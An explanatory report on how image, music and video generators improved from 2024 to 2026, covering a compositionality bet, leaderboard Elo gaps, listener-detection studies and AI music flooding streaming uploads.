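The scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 look like a climb with a larger last step. The best model gained three prompts in the two and a half years up to December 2024, or 1.2 a year. At that rate, the final two prompts would have taken about 1.7 years, but they came a little over three months later. By the AI Impacts formula, GPT-4o was about 1.4 years ahead of trend. If Imagen 3 deserved a four, which depends on the disputed fox, the lead shrinks to about four months.

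GPT-4o's first tries suggest a bigger change than the scores do. A model that draws such scenes correctly half the time would get all five right on the first try only about 3% of the time, so GPT-4o's success rate was probably well above half, compared with 22% for DALL-E 3. Alexander came to think that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, because those models had got some scenes right by coincidence. But Imagen 3 may already have closed much of the gap. The tester who scored it four out of five found the llama correct in three of four images.

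Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a cleaner comparison by giving ChatGPT the same prompts before and after OpenAI replaced its image generator. The prompts asked for ordinary things with something odd about their parts, such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin with no bridge. Ten came from Davis's *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts* (2022), and seven from an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI. Davis gave ChatGPT three chances at each prompt and explained the mistake after a wrong picture.

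*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024) reports the results of running the test on 10 November 2024, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3. The rabbit had two ears in all three pictures, although ChatGPT's text described four every time, and the ears grew larger with each attempt. The violin kept its bridge. In *Don't Ride This Bike! Generative AI's persistent trouble with compositionality and parts*, Marcus and Davis (2024) judged DALL-E 3 only slightly better than DALL-E 2 had been two years earlier. Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) had found similar weaknesses when they asked 178 people whether DALL-E 3's images matched prompts about relations, negation and number. None of the three kinds of prompt reliably got more than 50% agreement.

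Davis (2025) repeated the test on 8 July 2025, the day Alexander claimed his win. Failures had fallen from 11 of the 17 prompts to 4. According to Davis's notes, ChatGPT now got at least ten right on the first try, including the four-eared rabbit and the bridgeless violin, compared with three in November. ChatGPT still gave an aeroplane ordinary wings as well as eagle's wings, and it could not draw a bicycle with no wheels but an intact chain. It also failed a prompt Davis had added, for a bicycle with both pedals visible.

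These results support the idea of a late leap. After two years of slight improvement, most of the failures disappeared in eight months. How far ahead of trend that was depends on the November failure count. In 2022, DALL-E 2 had succeeded on only one of the prompts, and only partly. Using Davis's later count of 11 November failures, the July result was a little over two years ahead of the earlier pace. Using the 13 that Marcus and Davis counted at the time, it was more than five years ahead. The 2022 test also used a different procedure, so both estimates are rough. On GenEval's simpler scenes, the same change of generator put ChatGPT only about three months ahead.

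### What forecasters expected

At the end of 2022, two forecasting sites posted questions on whether an image model would win the bet, to Chen's satisfaction, during 2023. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, 187 traders put the chance at 62%. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows 90%, from 85 forecasters. That figure is undated but is probably the forecast when the question closed on 31 December 2023.

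The answer was no. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Manifold's 62% scores 0.38 and Metaculus's 90% scores 0.81, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But across the fifty questions in that year's contest, Metaculus did better than 99.5% of entrants and Manifold better than 89%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024).

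Both crowds were right that AI would improve enough to win the bet, but they expected it too soon. The winning model came out about fifteen months after the question closed. If the 90% does date from December 2023, though, they misjudged more than the technology. ChatGPT had offered DALL-E 3 since October, so forecasters could have tried the prompts and looked at the pictures, but they couldn't be sure how strictly Chen would grade them. Some Manifold users were furious at the verdict, which suggests they thought images that the raters failed should have passed.

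Both bettors misjudged the timing. Alexander's original guess of a few months was much too short, and the three-year bet gave him much more time. Vitor wrote afterwards that the forecast had been too pessimistic "but not by a lot", and pointed out that a two-year bet would have gone the other way. He was right about the two-year bet, going by the scores recorded by June 2024, but this is a weaker position than calling the problem AI-complete.

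The bet's outcome does not show whose explanation was right. Alexander expected better language models to solve the problem, and the image generator that won the bet was built into a language model. Marcus and Davis had written in December 2024 that the problem might need new technology, and they could reply that the built-in generator was new technology. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the gain came from the new design and how much from scale.

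### Did AI master compositionality?

Marcus responded the day after Alexander's announcement with *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won but denied that five prompts could show mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a company can prepare a model for any known set of problems without solving the general problem. Marcus then asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had both arms and the bear had two heads.

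Leaked prompts are a real concern but probably do not explain the win. A reply under Alexander's post, apparently his own, reported that the models did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty. Marcus found this too when GPT-4o correctly drew a scene much like those in the bet, a nightclub where a scientist held up a red basketball on a blue frisbee. A stronger objection is that the bet covered a narrow range of scenes, and Alexander himself supplied some evidence for it. When he asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, it drew the raven almost an arm's length from the fox's neck.

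Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He expects the problem to go away when models can draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. Small error rates also add up over a long prompt, as they do over the words on a poster. If a model gets each detail right 95% of the time, it would get a whole scene with fifty details right in only 8% of attempts. Anyone who keeps adding details can always find a prompt that a model, or a human artist, will get wrong.

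But length does not explain the four-eared rabbit, which has only one unusual detail. The difficulty is that nearly every rabbit in the training data has two ears. Alexander's readers reported the same problem with clocks, whose hands stayed near ten past ten whatever time the readers requested. One reader instead asked ChatGPT to write code to draw a watch at 3:20. The drawing was wrong, but the hands were no longer at ten past ten, and the reader concluded that the model understood the request and had trouble only in producing the picture. One attempt is weak evidence for that, and even if the reader is right, someone who needs a picture of a clock still gets the wrong time.

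Marcus offered Alexander a new bet, predicting that clear failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had just found half a dozen in less than an hour. "Easy" would need a definition before anyone could score the prediction, and a model could improve enormously without proving him wrong.

### Odd requests in 2026

The prediction has held so far, although the evidence from 2026 consists of individual trials. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* listed no further run of the body-parts test as of May. Marcus tested ChatGPT's latest image engine on bicycles that year and described the results in *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*. Marcus found that a labelled diagram looked better than earlier ones, but it named the large rear gear as the rear brake and had a spoke label pointing at empty space. A tall tandem with a rack and panniers had its rear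 gear-changing mechanism stuck in the back wheel. Marcus admitted that the average person could not draw a bicycle correctly either. Some of these mistakes take knowledge of bicycles to spot, whereas in 2022 anyone could see that DALL-E 2 had put the lipstick on the wrong character.

Others were still obvious. The programmer Will Keleher asks every new image generator for an art deco silhouette of a spider without its left front leg. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, he reports that the model was the first to remove a leg, but it removed the wrong one. Further requests produced a spider with five legs and a piece of the unwanted leg floating beside it. Someone more skilled at prompting later got the right spider after a few attempts. Under the rules of Alexander's bet, a correct picture within ten tries would count as a pass. But Keleher wanted to know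 what an ordinary user gets just by asking, and the model failed by that standard.

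## ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the record gap of April 2026

On 21 April 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator built on a model called GPT-Image-2. The same day Arena, a website where people vote between pictures from unnamed models, announced that GPT-Image-2 led its text-to-image leaderboard by 242 points, the largest gap it had recorded. The release had a much smaller effect on the number of people using ChatGPT than the March 2025 release did.

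### From Nano Banana to GPT-Image-2

OpenAI's main competitor was Google. On 26 August 2025, Google added a new image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, to its Gemini app. Google's *10 examples of Nano Banana* (Breuer, 2025) said the model could keep a person or pet consistent across edits and blend several photos together. OpenAI's generator struggled to keep people recognisable.

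*Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena's record of its updates, shows competing image models from Google and OpenAI arriving every few months. Google's Nano Banana Pro joined the leaderboard in November, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in December and Google's Nano Banana 2 in February 2026. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reports only small differences in their Arena scores, with Nano Banana 2 at 1,280, GPT Image 1.5 at 1,248 and Nano Banana Pro at 1,238.

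GPT-Image-2 worked differently. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) reports that it had a Thinking mode that could research the web, plan a layout and produce a consistent set of images. Toback's *A New Top Banana*, a post on a Duke University blog, says that before drawing anything, the model works out where each object should go, spaces the objects so that they don't merge, and checks the spelling and placement of any text. This is an outsider's account, since OpenAI has not disclosed the design, but planning of this kind would help with the long, detailed requests that earlier models got wrong.

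OpenAI aimed ChatGPT Images 2.0 at professionals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) reported that the company promised accurate charts, scientific diagrams and text in several languages. Toback was impressed but did not accept a reported accuracy of 99%. In one picture of a real place, the model correctly drew a breezeway that image generators almost always miss, but also added a building that does not exist.

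Before OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Takes Aim at Google with New Image Model* that people had been sharing the model's pictures for weeks and that it might already be on leaderboards under code names. Anyone following those posts could have predicted that a strong new model was coming soon, though probably not that it would take a record lead.

### From votes to ratings

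Voters on these boards see two pictures made from the same prompt and choose the better one without knowing which models made them. The site then finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. As in chess, the Elo gap gives the share that the higher-rated side should win, here a share of votes:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

With a lead of 242 points, voters should prefer GPT-Image-2 to the runner-up, Nano Banana 2, about 80% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−242/400)) ≈ 0.80. Nano Banana 2's earlier lead of 32 points over GPT Image 1.5 implied a rate of only 55%.

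A model can win a high share of votes with only a small advantage in quality. If one model misspells a single word on every poster and its rival never does, voters might choose the rival nearly every time. The formula also doesn't measure whether either picture is good enough to use.

### Why another board showed a smaller lead

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* also uses blind votes. In June 2026, GPT-Image-2 had a score of 1,339, with GPT Image 1.5 next at 1,265. Under the standard Elo formula, that 74-point gap gives GPT-Image-2 an expected win rate of about 60% against GPT Image 1.5 (1/(1 + 10^(−74/400)) ≈ 0.60).

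| Board | GPT-Image-2 compared with | Gap | Implied share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text to image, April | Nano Banana 2 | 242 | 80% |
| Arena, editing one image, April | Nano Banana Pro | 125 | 67% |
| Arena, editing several images, April | Nano Banana 2 | 90 | 63% |
| Artificial Analysis, June | Nano Banana 2 | 84 | 62% |
| Artificial Analysis, June | GPT Image 1.5 | 74 | 60% |
| Artificial Analysis, September | Nano Banana 2 | 47 | 57% |

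The choice of opponent cannot explain much of the difference, because GPT-Image-2 led the same model, Nano Banana 2, by 242 points on Arena and 84 on Artificial Analysis. The quality setting doesn't explain it either. Arena tested GPT-Image-2 at medium quality and Artificial Analysis tested it at high, which should have given Artificial Analysis the larger gap.

The two boards could disagree this much about the same pair of models, without either being wrong, if their mixes of prompts differed. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-Image-2 wins 95% of votes on prompts for dense text or a complicated layout, and 50% on simple ones, such as a sunset. It would win 80% of all votes if two thirds of the prompts were demanding, but 61% if only a quarter were. In February 2026 Arena began filtering out vague prompts, which may have favoured a model that was good at following detailed ones.

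Voters may also differ in whether they wrote the prompt. Those who did know what they wanted and may notice a missing detail, while those judging images made from someone else's prompt may choose the prettier picture.

Arena's figure was also very early. According to its changelog, Arena updated GPT-Image-2's score on 5 May to reflect the site's "full user base". Under a rule from September 2025, Arena treats the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The 242-point gap is a launch-day result, and later votes could have moved it in either direction.

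### How large was the jump?

By September, Artificial Analysis had reset its scale, which lowered GPT-Image-2's score to 1,171 even though the model had not gotten worse. Only the gaps between models' scores are meaningful. The September board rates old and new models together, so it can be used to compare OpenAI's two big releases.

The image generator that ChatGPT gained in March 2025, listed as GPT Image 1, scores 1,010. DALL-E 3, which it replaced, scores 776. That 234-point gap implies that voters would prefer the newer model 79% of the time. GPT-Image-2 is only 66 points above the model it replaced, GPT Image 1.5, which implies a 59% preference. ChatGPT's users therefore got a much bigger improvement in March 2025 than in April 2026.

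Willison (2026), in *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman compared the leap from GPT Image 1 to GPT-Image-2 with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-5. On the September leaderboard, GPT-Image-2 is 161 points ahead of GPT Image 1, which corresponds to winning 72% of votes between the two. More than half of that gain came earlier, with GPT Image 1.5.

The AI Impacts formula also gives GPT-Image-2 a modest lead on the September board, where the best score rose 114 points from April 2025 to February 2026, or about 11 a month. GPT-Image-2 then added 47 points in two months, which put it about two months ahead of trend. On Arena, the best score had risen 32 points between mid-December and late February. At that pace, GPT-Image-2's gain of 242 points put it about sixteen months ahead. The Arena lead is much larger, but it is measured against a very weak trend based on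 two scores taken ten weeks apart.

GPT Image 1's lead over the trend in March 2025 depends on where the trend begins. The model scores 95 points above the best earlier model, Google's Imagen 3 from December 2024. The top score had risen only 41 points in the year before Imagen 3, and at that rate GPT Image 1 would be about two years ahead. But if the trend starts with DALL-E 2 in 2022, when progress was much faster, the lead shrinks to three months.

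### The public response

Nano Banana made Gemini much more popular. 9to5Google's *Google Gemini is the top free iPhone app* reports that the app gained 23 million users in two weeks, during which people edited over 500 million images. Gemini passed ChatGPT to become the top iPhone app in the US and the UK, according to The Independent's *Google Gemini overtakes ChatGPT to top app charts* (2025). *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images* (Marini, 2025) put the total at over 5 billion creations by 2 October.

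In *Image Model Updates Drive 6.5x More AI App Downloads*, Randy Nelson of Appfigures, which estimates app downloads and sales, compared the surge with the one in March 2025. Nelson counted the downloads above each app's previous level in the 28 days after launch. Gemini gained about 22 million and ChatGPT about 12 million. But ChatGPT's users spent roughly $70 million more than before, while Gemini's spent only about $181,000 more. These estimates cover phone apps, not websites.

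A text-to-image leaderboard would be a poor guide to Nano Banana's success. The model scores 986 on the September board, slightly below the generator OpenAI had released five months earlier. Nano Banana's main attraction was editing people's own photos, which that board does not test.

The response to GPT-Image-2 was much weaker than in March 2025, when demand was so high that OpenAI had to ration access. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a hit in India* cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's app downloads rose 11% from the week before, but daily users and sessions rose only about 1%. India TV (2026) reported a 1.6% rise in website visits worldwide, although daily users in India rose 3.4%.

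ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, so a 1% rise could still mean millions of people. Existing users also made more pictures. LatestLY's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Usage Surges 50%* relays OpenAI's report that image usage rose more than 50% and that nearly 60% of daily users were new. They were presumably new to the image tool, since ChatGPT's total daily users had barely changed. In India alone, people made over a billion images in less than a month, according to an Altman post quoted by Business Today (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people worldwide were making more than 3 billion images a week in September, including those made through other companies' software. That is over four times the 700 million of the first week in March 2025, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the growth came before April 2026.

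The most likely explanation for the quieter launch is that ChatGPT had become good enough a year earlier to be useful for playful pictures, such as family cartoons. The new model was better at charts and crowded layouts, which matter to fewer people and are less fun to share. Any gains at work would also be hard to see in app downloads, because many professionals already had ChatGPT or used the model through other software.

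### When the best pictures are hard to rank

Everypixel, an image company that sells access to several of these models, tested GPT-Image-2 with professionals who produce commercial images. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports that in the first study, in May, four of these professionals assessed 34 pictures in 13 categories. They gave GPT-Image-2 an average of 9.8 out of 10 for following the prompt and judged nine categories ready for production without retouching. Unlike Elo ratings, these judgments are direct evidence about a usefulness threshold, though they rest on only two or three pictures per category.

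In August, thirteen professionals made 863 blind comparisons of images from GPT-Image-2, two other models (Qwen Image 2 and FLUX.2 Klein 9B) and real photographers, across 48 commercial scenes. Rebules concludes that people stop agreeing on which image is better once models are good enough. Weak models are easy to rank because they garble text or draw four objects instead of five. With strong models, one picture may follow the brief more closely while another has the better composition.

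GPT-Image-2 ranked above the photographs when Everypixel combined all the comparisons. But the professionals who compared the two directly found the photograph more plausible 51.7% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show a real difference. If the 863 comparisons were spread evenly over the six possible pairings, each pairing got about 144, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest preference. The test also left out Google's models, which Everypixel reviewed separately. It therefore supports the claim that GPT-Image-2 is hard to tell from photography more strongly than the claim that all the leading models are equally good.

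Rebules recommends choosing a model for the job, such as a fast one for thirty rough ideas and a slower one for the final picture. GPT-Image-2 took 40 to 90 seconds per image in the May study. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced a strong rival in August. On the September board of Artificial Analysis, Microsoft's model was only 23 points behind GPT-Image-2, which means voters would prefer GPT-Image-2 about 53% of the time. GPT-Image-2 cost $211 per thousand images at the high setting, compared with $38.90 for Microsoft's model, so the cheaper model would be the more important release for many buyers.

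OpenAI's next update shows how little of a model's usefulness a leaderboard score can capture. ChatGPT Images 2.5, released on 8 September, scored at most 24 points higher than GPT-Image-2 on the same leaderboard. But OpenAI said the update cut waiting times by up to half, made fewer changes to the parts of a picture that users wanted to keep, and let them draw a sketch as a guide. The Next Web considered the interface features more notable than the model research.

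### Pictures drawn through code

By late 2026, image models also had competition from language models that cannot output pictures but can write code that a computer turns into an image. One common format is SVG, which describes shapes, colours and lettering in text. Willison (2026) wrote in November, in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, that language models released in the second half of the year were much better at this than their predecessors.

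Willison asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon for a 1970s-style poster about the kakapo, a flightless New Zealand parrot, and told it to research the details first. The poster took several rounds of correction. The software he was using did not display SVG files, so the model could not see its mistakes, and Willison had to point out text that overflowed its labels. The final poster was solid, and Willison checked its population figures and found them correct.

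The SVG's main advantage was that Willison could still edit every part of it. In an SVG file, a designer can correct a date or move the bird without changing anything else, and the lettering uses real fonts. An image model produces a flat picture, so the user can request a change but cannot move one element directly, and zooming in may reveal odd glitches. Willison still prefers image models for photorealistic pictures, but he now considers code better for diagrams, posters and parts of websites. This is one experienced user's judgement, and he did not run a blind test.

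Willison had also misjudged the market. After Nano Banana and ChatGPT Images, he thought Anthropic's lack of an image generator was a serious gap in its products, but by November Claude was making attractive presentations and website designs through code. The September leaderboard from Artificial Analysis ranks 165 image models, none of them from Anthropic. Someone who followed only that leaderboard would have missed a major new way of making illustrations.

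## Music and video generators, 2024 to 2026

AI music and video generators improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but the public got much more warning about video. The American start-ups Suno and Udio released new music models with little notice. OpenAI showed clips from its Sora video model in February 2024, ten months before it sold access.

### From short clips to editable songs

OpenAI published a music model, Jukebox, in 2020. It could generate singing and instruments together, but it took about nine hours to produce a minute of murky sound. Suno and Udio later made music generation fast enough for casual use.

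| Release | Date | What users gained |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v3 | March 2024 | Two-minute songs with vocals from a short request |
| Udio | April 2024 | 32-second segments that users could extend into a song |
| Suno v3.5 | May 2024 | Songs of up to four minutes |
| Suno v4 | November 2024 | Cleaner sound and better vocals |
| Suno v4.5 | May 2025 | Songs of up to eight minutes |
| Suno v5 | September 2025 | More natural vocals, and a separate multi-track editor for top subscribers |
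| Suno v6 | September 2026 | More detailed editing, and prompts that include pictures or video |

*From Prompting to Describing* (2026) explains that Udio generates the first 32 seconds of a track directly from the user's prompt, whereas Suno first has a language model rewrite the prompt extensively. Udio later added a model that generates 130 seconds at once. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) tested this model and one other Udio variant.

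Song length soon stopped being a useful measure of progress. Increasing the maximum from half a minute to two minutes let users generate a song rather than a sample, and four minutes was enough for most pop music. Suno then doubled its maximum again, to eight minutes, but few users needed songs that long.

Editing became more important for users who cared about the result, since someone who disliked one line of a song did not want a completely new song. In 2024, Udio let users regenerate a chosen passage. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that v6 lets Suno's users replace a line of lyrics without regenerating the track, rework single sections and combine several recordings. In *Introducing v6* (2026), Suno's chief executive, Shulman, says the company built separate models because some creators want precision and control while others want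 something unexpected.

Legal agreements also changed what users could do. In October 2025 Udio settled a lawsuit with Universal Music and stopped letting people download their songs, which made the product much less useful even though the model was the same. Suno is retiring all its models before v6 under a settlement with Warner Music, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026).

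### Can listeners tell the difference?

In *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox*, 32 people heard eight excerpts by Jukebox and eight by humans. They identified the source correctly 66% of the time and found the human music more musical.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful test. They paired Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025 with songs by independent musicians from a collection that predates Suno. Of the 653 people who logged in, the researchers kept 308 who recognised Beethoven's Fifth in a final check and had not heard any of the other songs. Each person judged four pairs. Listeners who picked one song as the AI's were right 66% of the time when the two songs sounded alike, but only 53% of the time when the songs were paired at random, which is no better than guessing.

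These percentages exclude the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they could not tell. If those answers count as wrong, listeners identified the AI song only about a third of the time.

The gap between 53% and 66% may be partly due to which songs the researchers happened to use. The random pairs drew on only five AI songs and the similar pairs on ten, so a few obviously AI-generated songs among the ten could have raised the score. After the researchers adjusted for differences between listeners and pairs, chance alone would produce an effect of this size about one time in ten. The result on vocals is more informative. When the similar pairs had lyrics, listeners were right 75% of the time, and their comments mentioned vocals more than anything else. Listeners could therefore still recognize many Suno songs by their vocals, at least in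 versions up to early 2025. Scientific American noted that Suno had a more advanced model by the time the study appeared.

The most widely quoted result makes AI music seem much harder to detect. In October 2025 the research firm Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries for the French streaming service Deezer, which announced that 97% could not tell AI music from human music (Deezer, 2025). TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three tracks were rock, two of them AI-generated and one an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

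The 97% figure is so high partly because of the scoring. O'Brien's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* reports that anyone who got even one of the three tracks wrong counted as failing. People who flipped a coin for each track would fail 87.5% of the time. Deezer's listeners did worse than that, which suggests that something about these tracks misled them. O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people, and their guesses were right 43% of the time. Several thought one AI song was so obviously fake that it had to be a trap, so they guessed it was real.

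When listeners score near chance at telling generated music from human music, that doesn't prove the model is especially good. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, listeners with at least three years of conservatory-level training scored at chance on pieces from a small generator trained on very little music. They also misjudged most of the human pieces.

No researcher has repeated the same listening test on each new version of Suno or Udio, so no one can say how many years ahead of trend any version was. The closest thing to a sudden jump came in spring 2024, when users could first get a complete song with convincing singing from one short request. Later releases improved vocals and editing in smaller steps. Jukebox had shown four years earlier that AI singing was possible, but it didn't help predict when such songs would arrive. Suno's 2023 models,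 which made shorter and rougher songs, were a better guide to the timing.

### Half the uploads, little of the listening

Deezer has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025, when Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer* reported the first results. Later figures come from Deezer's announcements and press coverage of them, including TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming service Deezer says more than 18% of new content* (2025), Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

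| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | All other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | 50% | 90,000 |

AI uploads rose ninefold in 17 months, while other uploads stayed at roughly 90,000 a day, so the AI tracks seem to have added to the usual supply of music instead of replacing it. AI uploads then stopped growing, at least for a while. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, still put them at nearly 90,000 a day in October.

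Daily uploads of AI-generated tracks to Deezer rose most steeply between September and November 2025. They grew by 20,000 in those two months, as much as in the previous eight, putting them about six months ahead of the earlier trend. Suno had released v5 in late September, so a better model may have been the cause. But Deezer rounds its figures and was also improving its detector, and either could make the growth look more sudden than it was.

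Deezer reports that the detector catches 99.8% of AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. Deezer sells the detector, so it has a reason to advertise both the tool's accuracy and the size of the problem. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the tool can recognise only the output of certain generators, so the true number of AI tracks could be higher.

AI music makes up a very small share of listening. AI tracks accounted for about 0.5% of streams on Deezer in November 2025. Deezer (2026) put the share at 1% to 3% the following January, and it has stayed in that range since. Many of these streams come from bots that fraudsters use to play their own tracks and collect royalties. Deezer judged up to 85% of AI-track streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, depending on the month, compared with 8% of all streams. At the 85% rate, genuine plays of AI music would be about 0.15% to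 0.45% of all streams.

Apple Music has a similar imbalance. Oliver Schusser, one of its executives, said in April 2026 that entirely AI-generated songs made up more than a third of the tracks it received but less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*.

### Why supply outran demand

Uploading a song can be profitable even if hardly anyone wants to hear it. TechRadar's *Over half of all new music on streaming sites is now AI-generated* explains that streaming services generally pool royalties and divide them according to plays. A fraudster who uploads 10,000 tracks and has bots play each one 100 times gets a million plays without any track looking suspiciously popular. Before AI generators, making the tracks was the expensive part of this scheme. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that the main danger of AI music is this change in incentives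 rather than the abundance of music.

Streaming services already offered more music than anyone could hear in a lifetime, so a generator could make a passable song without giving people a reason to choose it. Much of the AI music was essentially spam, and Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public that his team had looked for a new musical scene or a shift among young people and found neither.

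Still, listening figures depend on more than demand. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason people play them so little. Streaming data also miss songs that people never upload, such as a birthday song sent directly to a friend. Suno could be very useful for making such songs without affecting Deezer's figures.

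Surveys suggest that attitudes toward AI music are not improving as the technology improves. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, as some people's views changed from positive to negative. In Deezer's surveys, the share of streaming users who would try fully AI-generated music out of curiosity fell from 66% in 2025 to 61% in 2026.

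Many people listen to AI music without knowing it. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track. AI music could still be a tiny share of what they listen to. If 0.5% of saved tracks were AI-generated, someone with 170 saved tracks would have about a 57% chance of having at least one.

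Listening could still grow if AI songs get better or if services recommend them. Barmack writes in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that the platforms are betting that today's low figures may not last.

### Video before and after release

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI published Sora clips of up to a minute, when public video generators typically made clips of a few seconds. It gave some artists and safety testers access, but paying customers couldn't use Sora until 9 December, when they could make clips of up to 20 seconds, a third of the length OpenAI had shown in February.

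| Model | First shown | First public access | Delay | What the first users got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 days | Silent clips of up to 20 seconds |
| Veo 3 (Google) | 20 May 2025 | 20 May 2025 | None | Eight-second clips with speech and other sound, on a US plan costing $250 a month |
| Sora 2 | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | None | Short clips with sound, by invitation in the US and Canada |

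The wait for Sora was about as long as the wait for GPT-4o's image generator. But customers could try realistic AI video sooner with Runway's Gen-3, whose realism had struck Mollick. It came out in mid-2024, about four months after the Sora demonstration. A forecast that some company would soon sell such a tool would have come true much earlier than a forecast that OpenAI would.

By 2025, companies were announcing models on the day they released them, so the announcements gave no warning, but there were still precursors. In June 2024, Google DeepMind demonstrated a separate system that added sound effects, music and speech to silent video, though it was bad at matching speech to lip movements. Anyone who saw it had eleven months' notice that video with sound was coming, but could not tell from it when the speech would become convincing.

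### What kept film-makers waiting

Early Sora users struggled mainly with control. The Canadian group Shy Kids used it in 2024 to make *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a balloon for a head. One member guessed that they had generated about 300 times as much footage as they used, which would be nearly seven hours for a film of about 80 seconds. Even so, they had to correct many shots by hand.

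Veo 3 removed the need to add speech separately, which made short jokes and adverts much easier to produce. Most shots in modern films are shorter than its eight-second limit, so the limit was a smaller problem than joining shots together. An actor's face, voice and clothes have to stay the same from one shot to the next, as does the furniture in the room.

Sora 2 dealt with part of this problem. Its app could put a realistic copy of the user into any scene, a feature first called cameos. This kept one person recognisable from clip to clip, but film-makers also have to control camera positions, props and performances. In February 2026 the Chinese company ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, which could follow reference pictures, video and sound, and generate several connected shots in one clip, though clips still lasted only about 15 seconds. Hollywood studios accused ByteDance of infringing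 their copyrights, and professional producers cannot easily sell work made with a tool in such a dispute.

OpenAI's Sora demonstration in February 2024 is the best candidate for a sudden jump in what video models could do, judging by the length and realism of the clips. However, OpenAI chose those clips and did not say how often the model failed. Users got the improvements in several steps, with realistic pictures in 2024, sound in May 2025, and better control after that. Veo 3, which added sound, was probably the largest step because it let people make a finished clip with spoken dialogue from one request. None of the releases was enough on its own for longer professional work.

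### The rise and fall of the Sora app

OpenAI released Sora 2 with a social media app in which people could share AI videos and put themselves and their friends in them. The company said the model might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", comparing it to the language model behind the first ChatGPT. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the app topped Apple's chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

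Downloads then fell quickly from about 3.3 million in November 2025, according to Appfigures estimates. ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success* reports that they fell 32% in December, when most apps gain users, and another 45% in January. By February they were down to about 1.1 million. The November peak may partly reflect wider access, because OpenAI released the Android version and opened the app to more countries that month.

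Downloads count new users and do not show how many people kept using the app. Spending peaked in December at $540,000 and fell 32% in January, less than downloads did, so some existing users were probably still paying. ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months* puts total in-app purchases at roughly $2.1 million, a tiny amount for a company of OpenAI's size.

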